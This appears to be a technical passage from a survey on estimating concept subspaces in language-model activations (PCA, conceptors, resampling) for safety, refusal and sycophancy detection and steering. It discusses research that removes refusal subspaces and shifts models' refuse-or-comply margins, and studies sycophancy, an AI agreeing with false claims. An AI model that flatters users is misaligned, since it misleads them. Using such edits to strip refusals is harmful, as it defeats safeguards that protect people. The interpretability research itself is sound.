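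Safety may resemble speaker identity more than speech sounds, because nobody can list every kind of harm. Park and colleagues tested this with their unsafe phrases in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. They estimated a subspace from six categories and measured how much of the seventh lay in it. The omitted category always had much lower coverage than the other six, and adding components did not close the gap. A safety subspace estimated from thousands of examples of fraud and violence may therefore still detect self-harm poorly.

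### Choosing the number of components

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. This can include many irrelevant directions and still miss the concept. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used LDA to find the direction in a Gemma model that best separates sycophantic responses from others. That direction accounted for only 0.1% of the variance, while the first principal component of what remained accounted for 46.6%. LDA can separate even randomly labelled texts when there are more dimensions than texts, but the paper reports high accuracy for its classifiers, so the signal is probably real.

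Sampling noise also inflates the explained variance. If 200 texts had vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the top 50 components would explain about a third of the sample's variance but only 1.2% of the variance of new texts. Researchers should therefore measure explained variance on texts they did not use to estimate the components.

A small sample can make the number of components too high or too low. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) estimates subspaces for tasks that a model infers from examples in its prompt, and keeps enough components to explain 98% of the variance. With few examples, this rule kept noisy directions that disappeared as the sample grew, although the dimension stayed between about 60 and 70. With pure noise, the number of components instead grows with the sample, since 200 texts can yield at most 199 components and larger samples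 can yield more.

For scoring texts, a held-out classification score is a better guide for choosing k. A researcher can estimate the components on one part of the data, compare values of k on a second, and report the final result on a third. If several values perform about equally well, the smallest is usually preferable because a subspace with fewer directions captures less nuisance variation.

The third part is necessary because the highest AUC among many scores tends to overstate how well that score works. On a test with 50 polite and 50 rude texts, a score unrelated to politeness has an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 16 such independent scores would have an AUC of about 0.60.

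The held-out score should also match the intended use. In the sycophancy work with activation scaling, k hardly affected the AUC in one model, but a poor choice of k made the effect of steering far less consistent on average.

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the search over k and layers, shows how high a score can get by chance. If the real labels do little better than the shuffled ones, the search explains most of the result. What this tests depends on the input:

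- **Pooled texts:** PCA does not use the labels, so the components stay the same. The test covers only the choice of sign, layer and k, and the training of any classifier.
- **Matched differences:** Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the difference, which has no effect on uncentred PCA. Forming new pairs at random, without regard to class, is a better comparison because it removes the contrast that the original pairs provided.

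A different shuffle tests whether a component reflects any structure. The researcher shuffles the values of each vector entry across the texts, independently of the other entries, which destroys the correlations between entries. The researcher then keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed those of the shuffled data. A component that passes this test may still represent length or topic.

### Why published sizes are not comparable

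Published estimates of the size of a concept subspace range from one dimension to well over a hundred. Much of this variation arises because researchers measured different things.

Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance among their persona vectors. Each vector is an average over many responses, which removes most of the variation in subject and syntax. In individual responses from ordinary conversations, the persona components explained only 19.4–33.6% of the variance.

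For sycophancy, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* chose 100 or 150 components but tested no value below 50. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used eight components for each of several kinds of sycophancy. Adding them to a neutral run of the model reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for one kind and 86% for another, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%. Eight components were enough to induce sycophancy but did not contain everything that sustains it, so neither eight nor 100 is the dimension of sycophancy.

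*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) studied 55 kinds of harmful request, such as employment scams and racial hate. For each kind, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. They computed the singular value decomposition of the 55 classifiers' weight vectors. In a Llama model, one component accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length at every layer but one.

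This low rank shows that the classifiers resemble one another, but not that the activations for harmful requests vary along a single line. For example, if each weight vector had a shared part with a squared length of 19 and a part unique to its category with a squared length of 1, the shared direction would account for 95% of the total squared length, even if the unique parts pointed in 55 different directions. The shared part could represent harmfulness or any other difference between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones, which came from another dataset.

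Shah and colleagues also removed each classifier's direction from the activations and trained new classifiers. These were again highly accurate, so the harmful and harmless prompts differed along more than one direction. With so few prompts in each category, some of these differences may be accidental. The original classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on test data from the same datasets but only 65% on other datasets.

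The number of examples can also limit the estimate. Park and colleagues report an effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variance, of about 22 for each unsafe category and 187 for all seven together. They had 30 phrases per category, so the effective rank could not exceed 30 for a single category or, if the combined set used the same phrases, 210 for all seven. Both values may partly reflect the number of phrases.

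| Source | Vectors analysed | How the number was chosen | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Average activations for 377–463 role vectors | 70% of variance | 4–19 |
| *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* | 200 differences between activations | Highest AUC among four options | 100 or 150 |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Differences from neutral activations | Effect of adding the directions | 8 |
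| *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* | Activations for a task | 98% of variance | 60–70 |
| Shah and colleagues | Weights of 55 classifiers | 95% of squared length | 1 at most layers |
| Park and colleagues | Embeddings of unsafe phrases | Effective rank | About 22 per category |

### Conceptors as a soft cut-off

With a fixed cut-off, the tenth component may count fully and the eleventh not at all, even if their eigenvalues are almost equal. A conceptor avoids this by giving every direction a weight between 0 and 1. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks. If R is the covariance matrix of the examples, the conceptor is

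C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The positive number α is called the aperture. C has the same eigenvectors as R, but it replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ/(λ + α⁻²). If α is 1 and the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09. A one-dimensional PCA subspace gives the same directions weights of 1, 0 and 0.

The formula balances changing the example vectors as little as possible, which favours large weights, against keeping the entries of C small, which favours small weights. The aperture sets this balance. As it rises, every weight increases and C approaches an ordinary projection onto the span of all the examples.

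Unlike a projection, a conceptor changes the result further when applied a second time. In the example, the weights would become 0.81, 0.25 and about 0.01. The part a conceptor leaves out is also generally not orthogonal to the part it keeps, so their squared lengths don't add up to the squared length of the whole vector. A score based on Cx therefore needs its own definition and calibration.

The researcher still has to choose the aperture. A conceptor also still ranks directions by variance, so if the examples differ mostly in topic, topic gets the largest weight. It doesn't correct sampling error either. In the spiked example with 200 texts, the largest eigenvalue is about 33.5, and the largest from noise alone is about 30.5. With α⁻² set to 20, their directions would get weights of 0.63 and 0.60.

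The evidence on steering with conceptors is not encouraging so far. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* reports a comparison in which the average rank correlation between conceptor strength and honesty was −0.23. The paper attributes the weak results to using one fixed matrix for all inputs, but its own method also applies a fixed matrix to every input, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison tested only steering, so conceptors might still be useful for scoring text.

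### A resampling check

Researchers can measure the stability of a subspace by estimating it twice from separate texts:

1. Split the examples at random into two halves, keeping matched pairs together.
2. Run the whole procedure on each half with the same k. Call the resulting matrices of directions U and V.
3. Compute the singular values of UᵀV. These are the cosines of the k principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the two closest directions in the subspaces. Each further angle comes from the closest remaining pair at right angles to those already chosen.
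4. Average the squared cosines to get the overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles.
5. Repeat with other random splits and report the spread.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) uses this overlap, under the name Grassmann similarity, to compare subspaces for sycophantic and factual agreement. Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of k/d, which is about 0.002 for ten components in 4,096 dimensions.

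An overlap well above k/d is only a minimum requirement. In the spiked example with 200 texts, the first components from the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.12 and an overlap of 0.013. This overlap is 55 times the chance value of 1/4,096, but the directions would still be 83 degrees apart. With real activations, a few dominant directions can also produce a high overlap between subspaces for unrelated concepts, so comparing against subspaces estimated in the same way for other concepts is a stricter test than comparing against k/d.

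The individual angles are also worth reporting. Two planes with principal angles of 10 and 80 degrees have an overlap of 0.5, as do two planes with angles of 45 and 45 degrees. Only the first pair has a direction almost in common, which a researcher could keep while discarding the other direction in each plane.

Bootstrapping, which draws texts with replacement, is a common alternative. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) re-estimates its subspace from bootstrap samples and averages 1 − sin θ over the principal angles θ with a reference subspace. This measure is stricter than the overlap. For example, if every angle is 30 degrees, it equals 0.5 and the overlap equals 0.75. However, if the reference comes from the full set of texts, the bootstrap estimates share texts with it and will seem more stable than estimates from new texts would.

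Park and colleagues ran this kind of check on their unsafe phrases, using separate subsets of 5, 10 and 20. The angles were large for the small subsets and shrank as the subsets grew. Thirty phrases cannot provide two separate subsets of 20, so the largest subsets must have overlapped unless the researchers used more phrases. The subspaces for unsafe categories were no more stable than those for harmless ones.

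Random splits measure only the effect of drawing different texts from the same collection. If polite texts are longer than rude ones throughout the collection, both halves may yield nearly the same direction, but one that represents length. To test whether a safety subspace extends to new kinds of harm, a researcher should assign whole categories to one half or the other, for example fraud and violence to one and self-harm and hate to the other.

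## Whether a subspace belongs to one behaviour and affects it

A high AUC shows that a score predicts a label. It does not show that the subspace carries only this concept (premise 6) or that the model uses the subspace to produce the behaviour, though these claims often accompany it. Prediction, specificity and causal effect therefore need separate tests.

### A safety score that follows the subject

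Suppose a model represents a request's subject along one axis, with chemistry at 3 and email at −3, and its harmfulness along another, with harmful requests at 1 and harmless ones at −1. The model refuses whenever the harmfulness coordinate is positive. A researcher collects 100 harmful requests, 95 of them about chemistry, and 100 harmless ones, 95 of them about email. The first principal component is (0.96, 0.29), only 17 degrees from the subject axis. For simplicity, this example uses the subject axis itself as the "safety subspace".

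A threshold at zero classifies 95% of the requests correctly by harm, but it also identifies the subject of every request, so the subspace separates the requests more clearly by subject than by harm. If harm and subject were unrelated in a new set of requests, the score would predict harm no better than chance. Setting every subject coordinate to zero does not change which requests the model refuses, because their harm coordinates stay the same.

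*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that control robots. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) shows "weak decodability" if it works on data like its training data. "Strong decodability" requires the same probe to work on inputs altered so that the right answer changes. If the target in training was always a red mug, a probe meant to locate the target may instead locate the red mug, and only altered inputs would expose this. A third property, steerability, requires that editing the activation changes what the robot does.

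Zou and colleagues ran into the specificity problem with their own detectors. Their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" when the model said it would not use the gun on a group of children. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the detector may not reliably track intent.

### Purity and interference

Besides retention and leakage, Naowarat and colleagues measure specificity, using two error rates. Purity is the error rate of a classifier predicting a second concept from inside the subspace, so higher is better. Interference is the error rate for the second concept after the subspace is removed, so lower is better.

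For example, suppose politeness moves a text by 1 or −1 along the first of two axes. Formality moves it by (0.5, 1) or (−0.5, −1), so the two concepts overlap along the first axis. All four combinations are equally common, and each coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The politeness subspace is the first axis, and logistic regression predicts politeness from it with 92% accuracy.

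| Measure for formality | Error in the example | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 42% | 50%, as for guessing | 2.0%, as on the full embedding |
| Interference | 2.3% | 2.0%, as on the full embedding | 50%, as for guessing |

The imperfect purity causes classification errors, even though both values look good. About 16% of rude formal letters score above zero and so count as polite, compared with 0.1% of rude informal ones. Low interference doesn't prevent these errors, because it only means that formality can still be read elsewhere.

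Measured purity also depends on the test texts. If 80% of polite letters were formal and 80% of rude ones informal, even a perfect politeness score would predict formality with 80% accuracy. The direction's purity would then be 20%, even though it represented only politeness. Measuring purity therefore requires texts in which the two concepts vary independently.

Both measures can give different results when the two concepts are swapped. In the BERT biographies, the gender subspace scored close to the best possible values when tested against profession, which is unsurprising because a single direction can do little to distinguish 28 professions. The profession subspace has more directions, and a classifier could partly predict gender from it. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated that subspace with LEACE, removing it also made gender harder to predict.

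Specificity also tends to fall as a subspace grows. The speaker subspace in the speech model steadily lost purity as it grew to 700 dimensions. Interference stayed low up to 500 dimensions, which suggests that the model stores information about speech sounds redundantly.

### Four kinds of evidence

Purity and interference show what a classifier can read, but not what the model uses. Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment.

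| Evidence | Procedure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict labels from the scores of new texts | The activations contain a signal that goes with the concept | Whether the signal is the concept, and whether the model uses it |
| Manipulation | Strengthen or weaken the activity along a direction | Changing the activations in this way can change behaviour | Whether the model normally produces the behaviour this way, and what else changes |
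| Termination | Remove the subspace and look for a loss of performance | The behaviour depends on something in the subspace | Whether that something is the concept, or whether removal caused general damage |
| Recovery | Remove the concept completely, then restore only the subspace | The subspace is sufficient to bring the behaviour back | Whether another subspace would work equally well |

Zou and colleagues describe termination as a test of necessity. A positive result supports necessity only if removing other directions of similar size does less damage. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, so a negative result does not show that the subspace is unused. Recovery is difficult for a similar reason, since high leakage means the first step has not removed the concept.

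They ran the first three tests on directions for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They counted a success when a sentiment classifier rated the continuation with the direction added as more positive. Sentiment is only a proxy for utility, so a direction for cheerful wording could pass this test.

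Logistic regression predicted utility best, but its direction barely changed the model's behaviour. A direction from the difference between two prompts did well on the correlation and manipulation tests, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA did reasonably well on all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall. Ranking the methods by prediction alone would therefore have been a poor guide to their causal effects.

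Zou and colleagues warn that a method that works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it. They add that a reading method deserves more trust if it also allows control, because successful control is causal evidence. This is a good rule for claims about how a model works. For a detector that only has to flag texts, accuracy on realistic data matters more, and a direction the model does not use may still help.

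In their honesty experiment, adding a fixed reading vector for honesty modestly raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A "contrast vector", computed for each input from a truthful and an untruthful prompt, raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0% respectively, but required more than three times as much computation. Using the same vector for every text may be too crude to change answers to many different questions.

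### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Part of the difference arises because the direction that best separates two classes can differ from the direction between their averages. In an earlier example, the average rude text was at (−1, −1) and the average polite text at (1, 1), but the best linear classifier used the direction (0.97, 0.24).

Adding the difference between the averages, (2, 2), to the average rude text moves it to the polite average. Moving it the same distance along the classifier's direction instead puts it at (1.74, −0.31). The classifier would classify this point as polite, but the second coordinate is still on the rude side, so a model whose wording depended on that coordinate would still produce rude text.

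This fits the finding in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) that the best directions for steering are closer to the difference of means than the best directions for prediction are.

A classifier, or probe, may also rely on features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output much more than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

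Adding directions does not necessarily improve control over a behaviour. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that probes could predict how errors affected a model's written reasoning, then tried to change this behaviour along one direction and along sets of two, four and eight. One set combined a difference of means with principal components. Control was weak and unreliable, and most of the effect came from strong interventions along many of the probe's directions, not from the set with principal components. PCA's good results on utility therefore do not hold in general.

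The stage of training may matter too. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed fixed directions through training and found that they became readable long before interventions along them affected the output. At most model sizes and stages of training, the directions had no causal effect.

A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the subspace has no effect on the behaviour. The added vector may be too small, or it may push some answers one way and others the opposite way, leaving the average unchanged. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no effect from adding small vectors along a truth direction in two of its experimental conditions. To test for cancellation, it then chose the sign of the vector from the correct answers, but could rule cancellation out for only one group of trials.

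A successful intervention may also have other effects. Models may represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so different features have to share directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out that steering along one feature then inevitably disturbs others.

### Side effects within refusal and sycophancy

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of such side effects for PCA subspaces. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories that a model might refuse. They repeated the analysis on three of the models with eight categories from existing jailbreak datasets, which contain requests meant to test a model's safeguards. A third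 dataset covers sycophancy about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion.

For the main dataset, the measurements work as follows:

1. Present each request with two instructions, one favouring compliance and one favouring refusal, and subtract the two last-token activations.
2. Centre the differences and apply PCA.
3. Measure the "decision margin", the log-probability that the model answers "REFUSE" minus the log-probability that it answers "COMPLY".
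4. Pool the differences from all categories and find the two principal components whose scores correlate most strongly with the margin. These span the "decision subspace".
5. Project the decision subspace out of each category's differences, apply PCA again and keep two components.
6. Compare the resulting category subspaces by the average squared cosine of their principal angles.

To measure side effects, Sharma and colleagues projected one category's subspace out of the activations and recorded how the margin changed for new requests in every category. They used subspaces estimated before removing the decision subspace. A change of 3 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" by about 20. The table gives the average size of the change over the last 12 layers, regardless of direction.

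| Model | Average overlap between categories | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Effect of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The effects were 147 to 319 times as large as those of random subspaces, so the PCA subspaces clearly affect the margin. But they are not specific to one category, because each subspace's effect on other categories was over 90% as large as the effect on its own. Random subspaces are also a lenient comparison, because two random directions contain very little of an activation. Two principal components may contain much more, so removing them could disturb the model whatever they represent. Leading components from an unrelated contrast would be a fairer baseline.

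Subspace size mattered here too. At one layer of Gemma, a single component changed the category's own margin by an average of 2.1 and the other categories' margins by 1.2. With two components, the changes were 4.3 and 3.8. With three, they were 4.2 and 5.1, so the third component increased the side effects without strengthening the intended effect.

### Asymmetry, overlap and the decision subspace

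Side effects between two behaviours were often much larger one way than the other. In Gemma, removing the subspace for requests against platform policy changed the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the subspace for harmful requests changed the margin for requests against policy by only 0.21.

Overlap alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because the overlap between two subspaces is the same in both directions. Sharma and colleagues propose that side effects are larger when the two subspaces overlap and the removed one is also close to the decision subspace. The evidence for each condition is mixed.

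Overlap correlated with side-effect size at 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, accounting for about 18%, 5% and 3% of the variance. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama and 0.21 in Gemma, but the pattern differed in Mistral.

The next table shows the smallest angle between each category's subspace and the decision subspace at the eighth layer from the output. It also shows how much removing each category's subspace affects the other four categories on average.

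| Category removed | Gemma-2-9B, angle | Gemma-2-9B, effect | Mistral-7B, angle | Mistral-7B, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49.0° | 7.8 | 64.5° | 15.2 |
| Copyright | 37.2° | 3.2 | 71.6° | 1.5 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75.2° | 7.4 | 34.9° | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 57.2° | 0.3 | 72.8° | 0.2 |
| Sexual content | 79.7° | 0.8 | 56.4° | 16.8 |

Closeness to the decision subspace, meaning a small angle to it, may contribute to side effects but does not predict them reliably. The category closest to the decision subspace in Mistral had one of the smallest effects, and a distant category in Gemma had one of the largest. For the larger models, bigger angles went with stronger effects in several cases, according to an appendix.

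In these two models, removing any one subspace changed the margin by a similar amount in every category, with differences of about 2 or less. In Mistral, for example, removing the subspace for sexual content changed the margin by 16.2 to 17.7 in all five categories. The asymmetry in these models is therefore mostly due to some removals having a large effect on every category, including their own, and others having little effect on any. It does not require a special pathway from one category to another. The effects were less uniform in Llama-3-8B, where removing the subspace for sexual content changed the margin by 5.01 for harmful requests but 1.39 for copyright requests.

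The projection itself may contribute to the uniformity in Gemma and Mistral. It sets coordinates to zero instead of to their average across requests, so part of the change is the subtraction of that average, which is the same for every request. Repeating the experiment with the average restored would show how much of the side effect remains.

Each experiment also compared categories within a single behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested whether changing refusal of one kind of request affects refusal of another, and whether changing sycophancy on one subject affects sycophancy on another. They did not test whether changing refusal affects sycophancy. The results are strong evidence against separate linear controls for different kinds of refusal, but weaker evidence about behaviours with less in common.

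### Related behaviours or a poor estimate

Arguably, an accurate method should find overlap. Refusing to help with fraud and refusing to help with violence are both refusals, and agreeing with a false claim about mathematics resembles agreeing with one about science. Naowarat and colleagues make the more general point that a subspace cannot score well on purity and interference if the concepts themselves are entangled.

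The sycophancy results support this reply. Mathematics and science overlapped more than any other pair in all three models tested (0.84 in Gemma, 0.56 in Llama and 0.67 in Mistral). Matters of opinion generally overlapped less with the factual subjects. This agreement across models is unlikely to come from chance errors in estimation, although similar example questions could also produce it.

The refusal results fit the reply less well. Deceptive requests and requests for sexual content had the highest overlap of the ten pairs in Gemma (0.69), but the lowest in Llama (0.41) and Mistral (0.12). The meaning of the categories does not change between models, so either the models organise them very differently or the estimates are unreliable.

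A resampling check suggests that unreliable estimates are at least part of the answer. Sharma and colleagues re-estimated each category's subspace from resampled training requests, at the eighth layer from the output. Estimates for the same category had an average overlap of 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral, compared with 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31 for different categories. So in Mistral, a category's subspace was hardly more similar to its own re-estimate than to other categories' subspaces. This is not surprising with only about 60 training requests per category, but it makes it hard to say which subspace belongs to which category.

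More examples and better matching can correct a poor estimate of the subspace, but they cannot separate concepts that a model represents along shared directions. Which of these problems causes the errors matters less to someone using the score as a detector, because the score misjudges the same texts either way.

### Transfer between models

If a direction reflected an accident of one model's training, we would have little reason to expect it in another. However, comparing directions across models requires a translation, because the axes of their embedding spaces do not correspond and may differ in number. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for example, fits a rotation between two models on some shared concepts and tests it on others.

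Directions transfer more easily between closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted directions for ten traits from two variants of the OLMo-3-7B model. Each variant's directions helped to predict text that the other had written while displaying the trait, but directions did not help in this way between models from different families. In one comparison on ordinary text, a variant's own directions reduced the prediction loss by 61.3%, and the other variant's directions reduced it by 57.3%.

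Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, transferred directions between model families with a different kind of translation. They computed the directions as differences of means for ten properties, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, in models from five families. They then gave every model the same 300 "anchor" prompts and described each direction by its cosines with the 300 centred anchor activations, so a direction in any model becomes a list of 300 numbers that can be compared across models.

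Directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that maximised this similarity, which inflates the figures somewhat. The similarity was fairly stable across the middle layers, so the choice of layer probably does not explain most of it.

They then trained classifiers on all but one family and tested them on the family left out. The average AUC was 0.95 for the first four families and 0.74 for Gemma. The classifiers may partly be detecting differences in subject or source. The toxicity examples, for instance, contrast online comments with news articles, and the mathematics problems come from a different benchmark than their negative examples. For the first four families, the AUC averaged 0.985 on the four properties whose positive and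 negative examples came from different sources and 0.92 on the six where both came from the same source, so a good deal of transfer remains when the source is the same.

Steering also transferred for at least some properties. Kim and Han averaged the directions from the other four families and translated the result into Mistral's space. Mistral's refusal rate rose by 22 percentage points on familiar data, and by 43 and 46 points on two other datasets, between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings. A random direction had almost no effect.

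The transferred mathematics direction changed the style of Mistral's answers without making them more correct. It may represent what mathematical text looks like rather than the ability to solve problems, and a direction for style could transfer between models just as well as one for ability.
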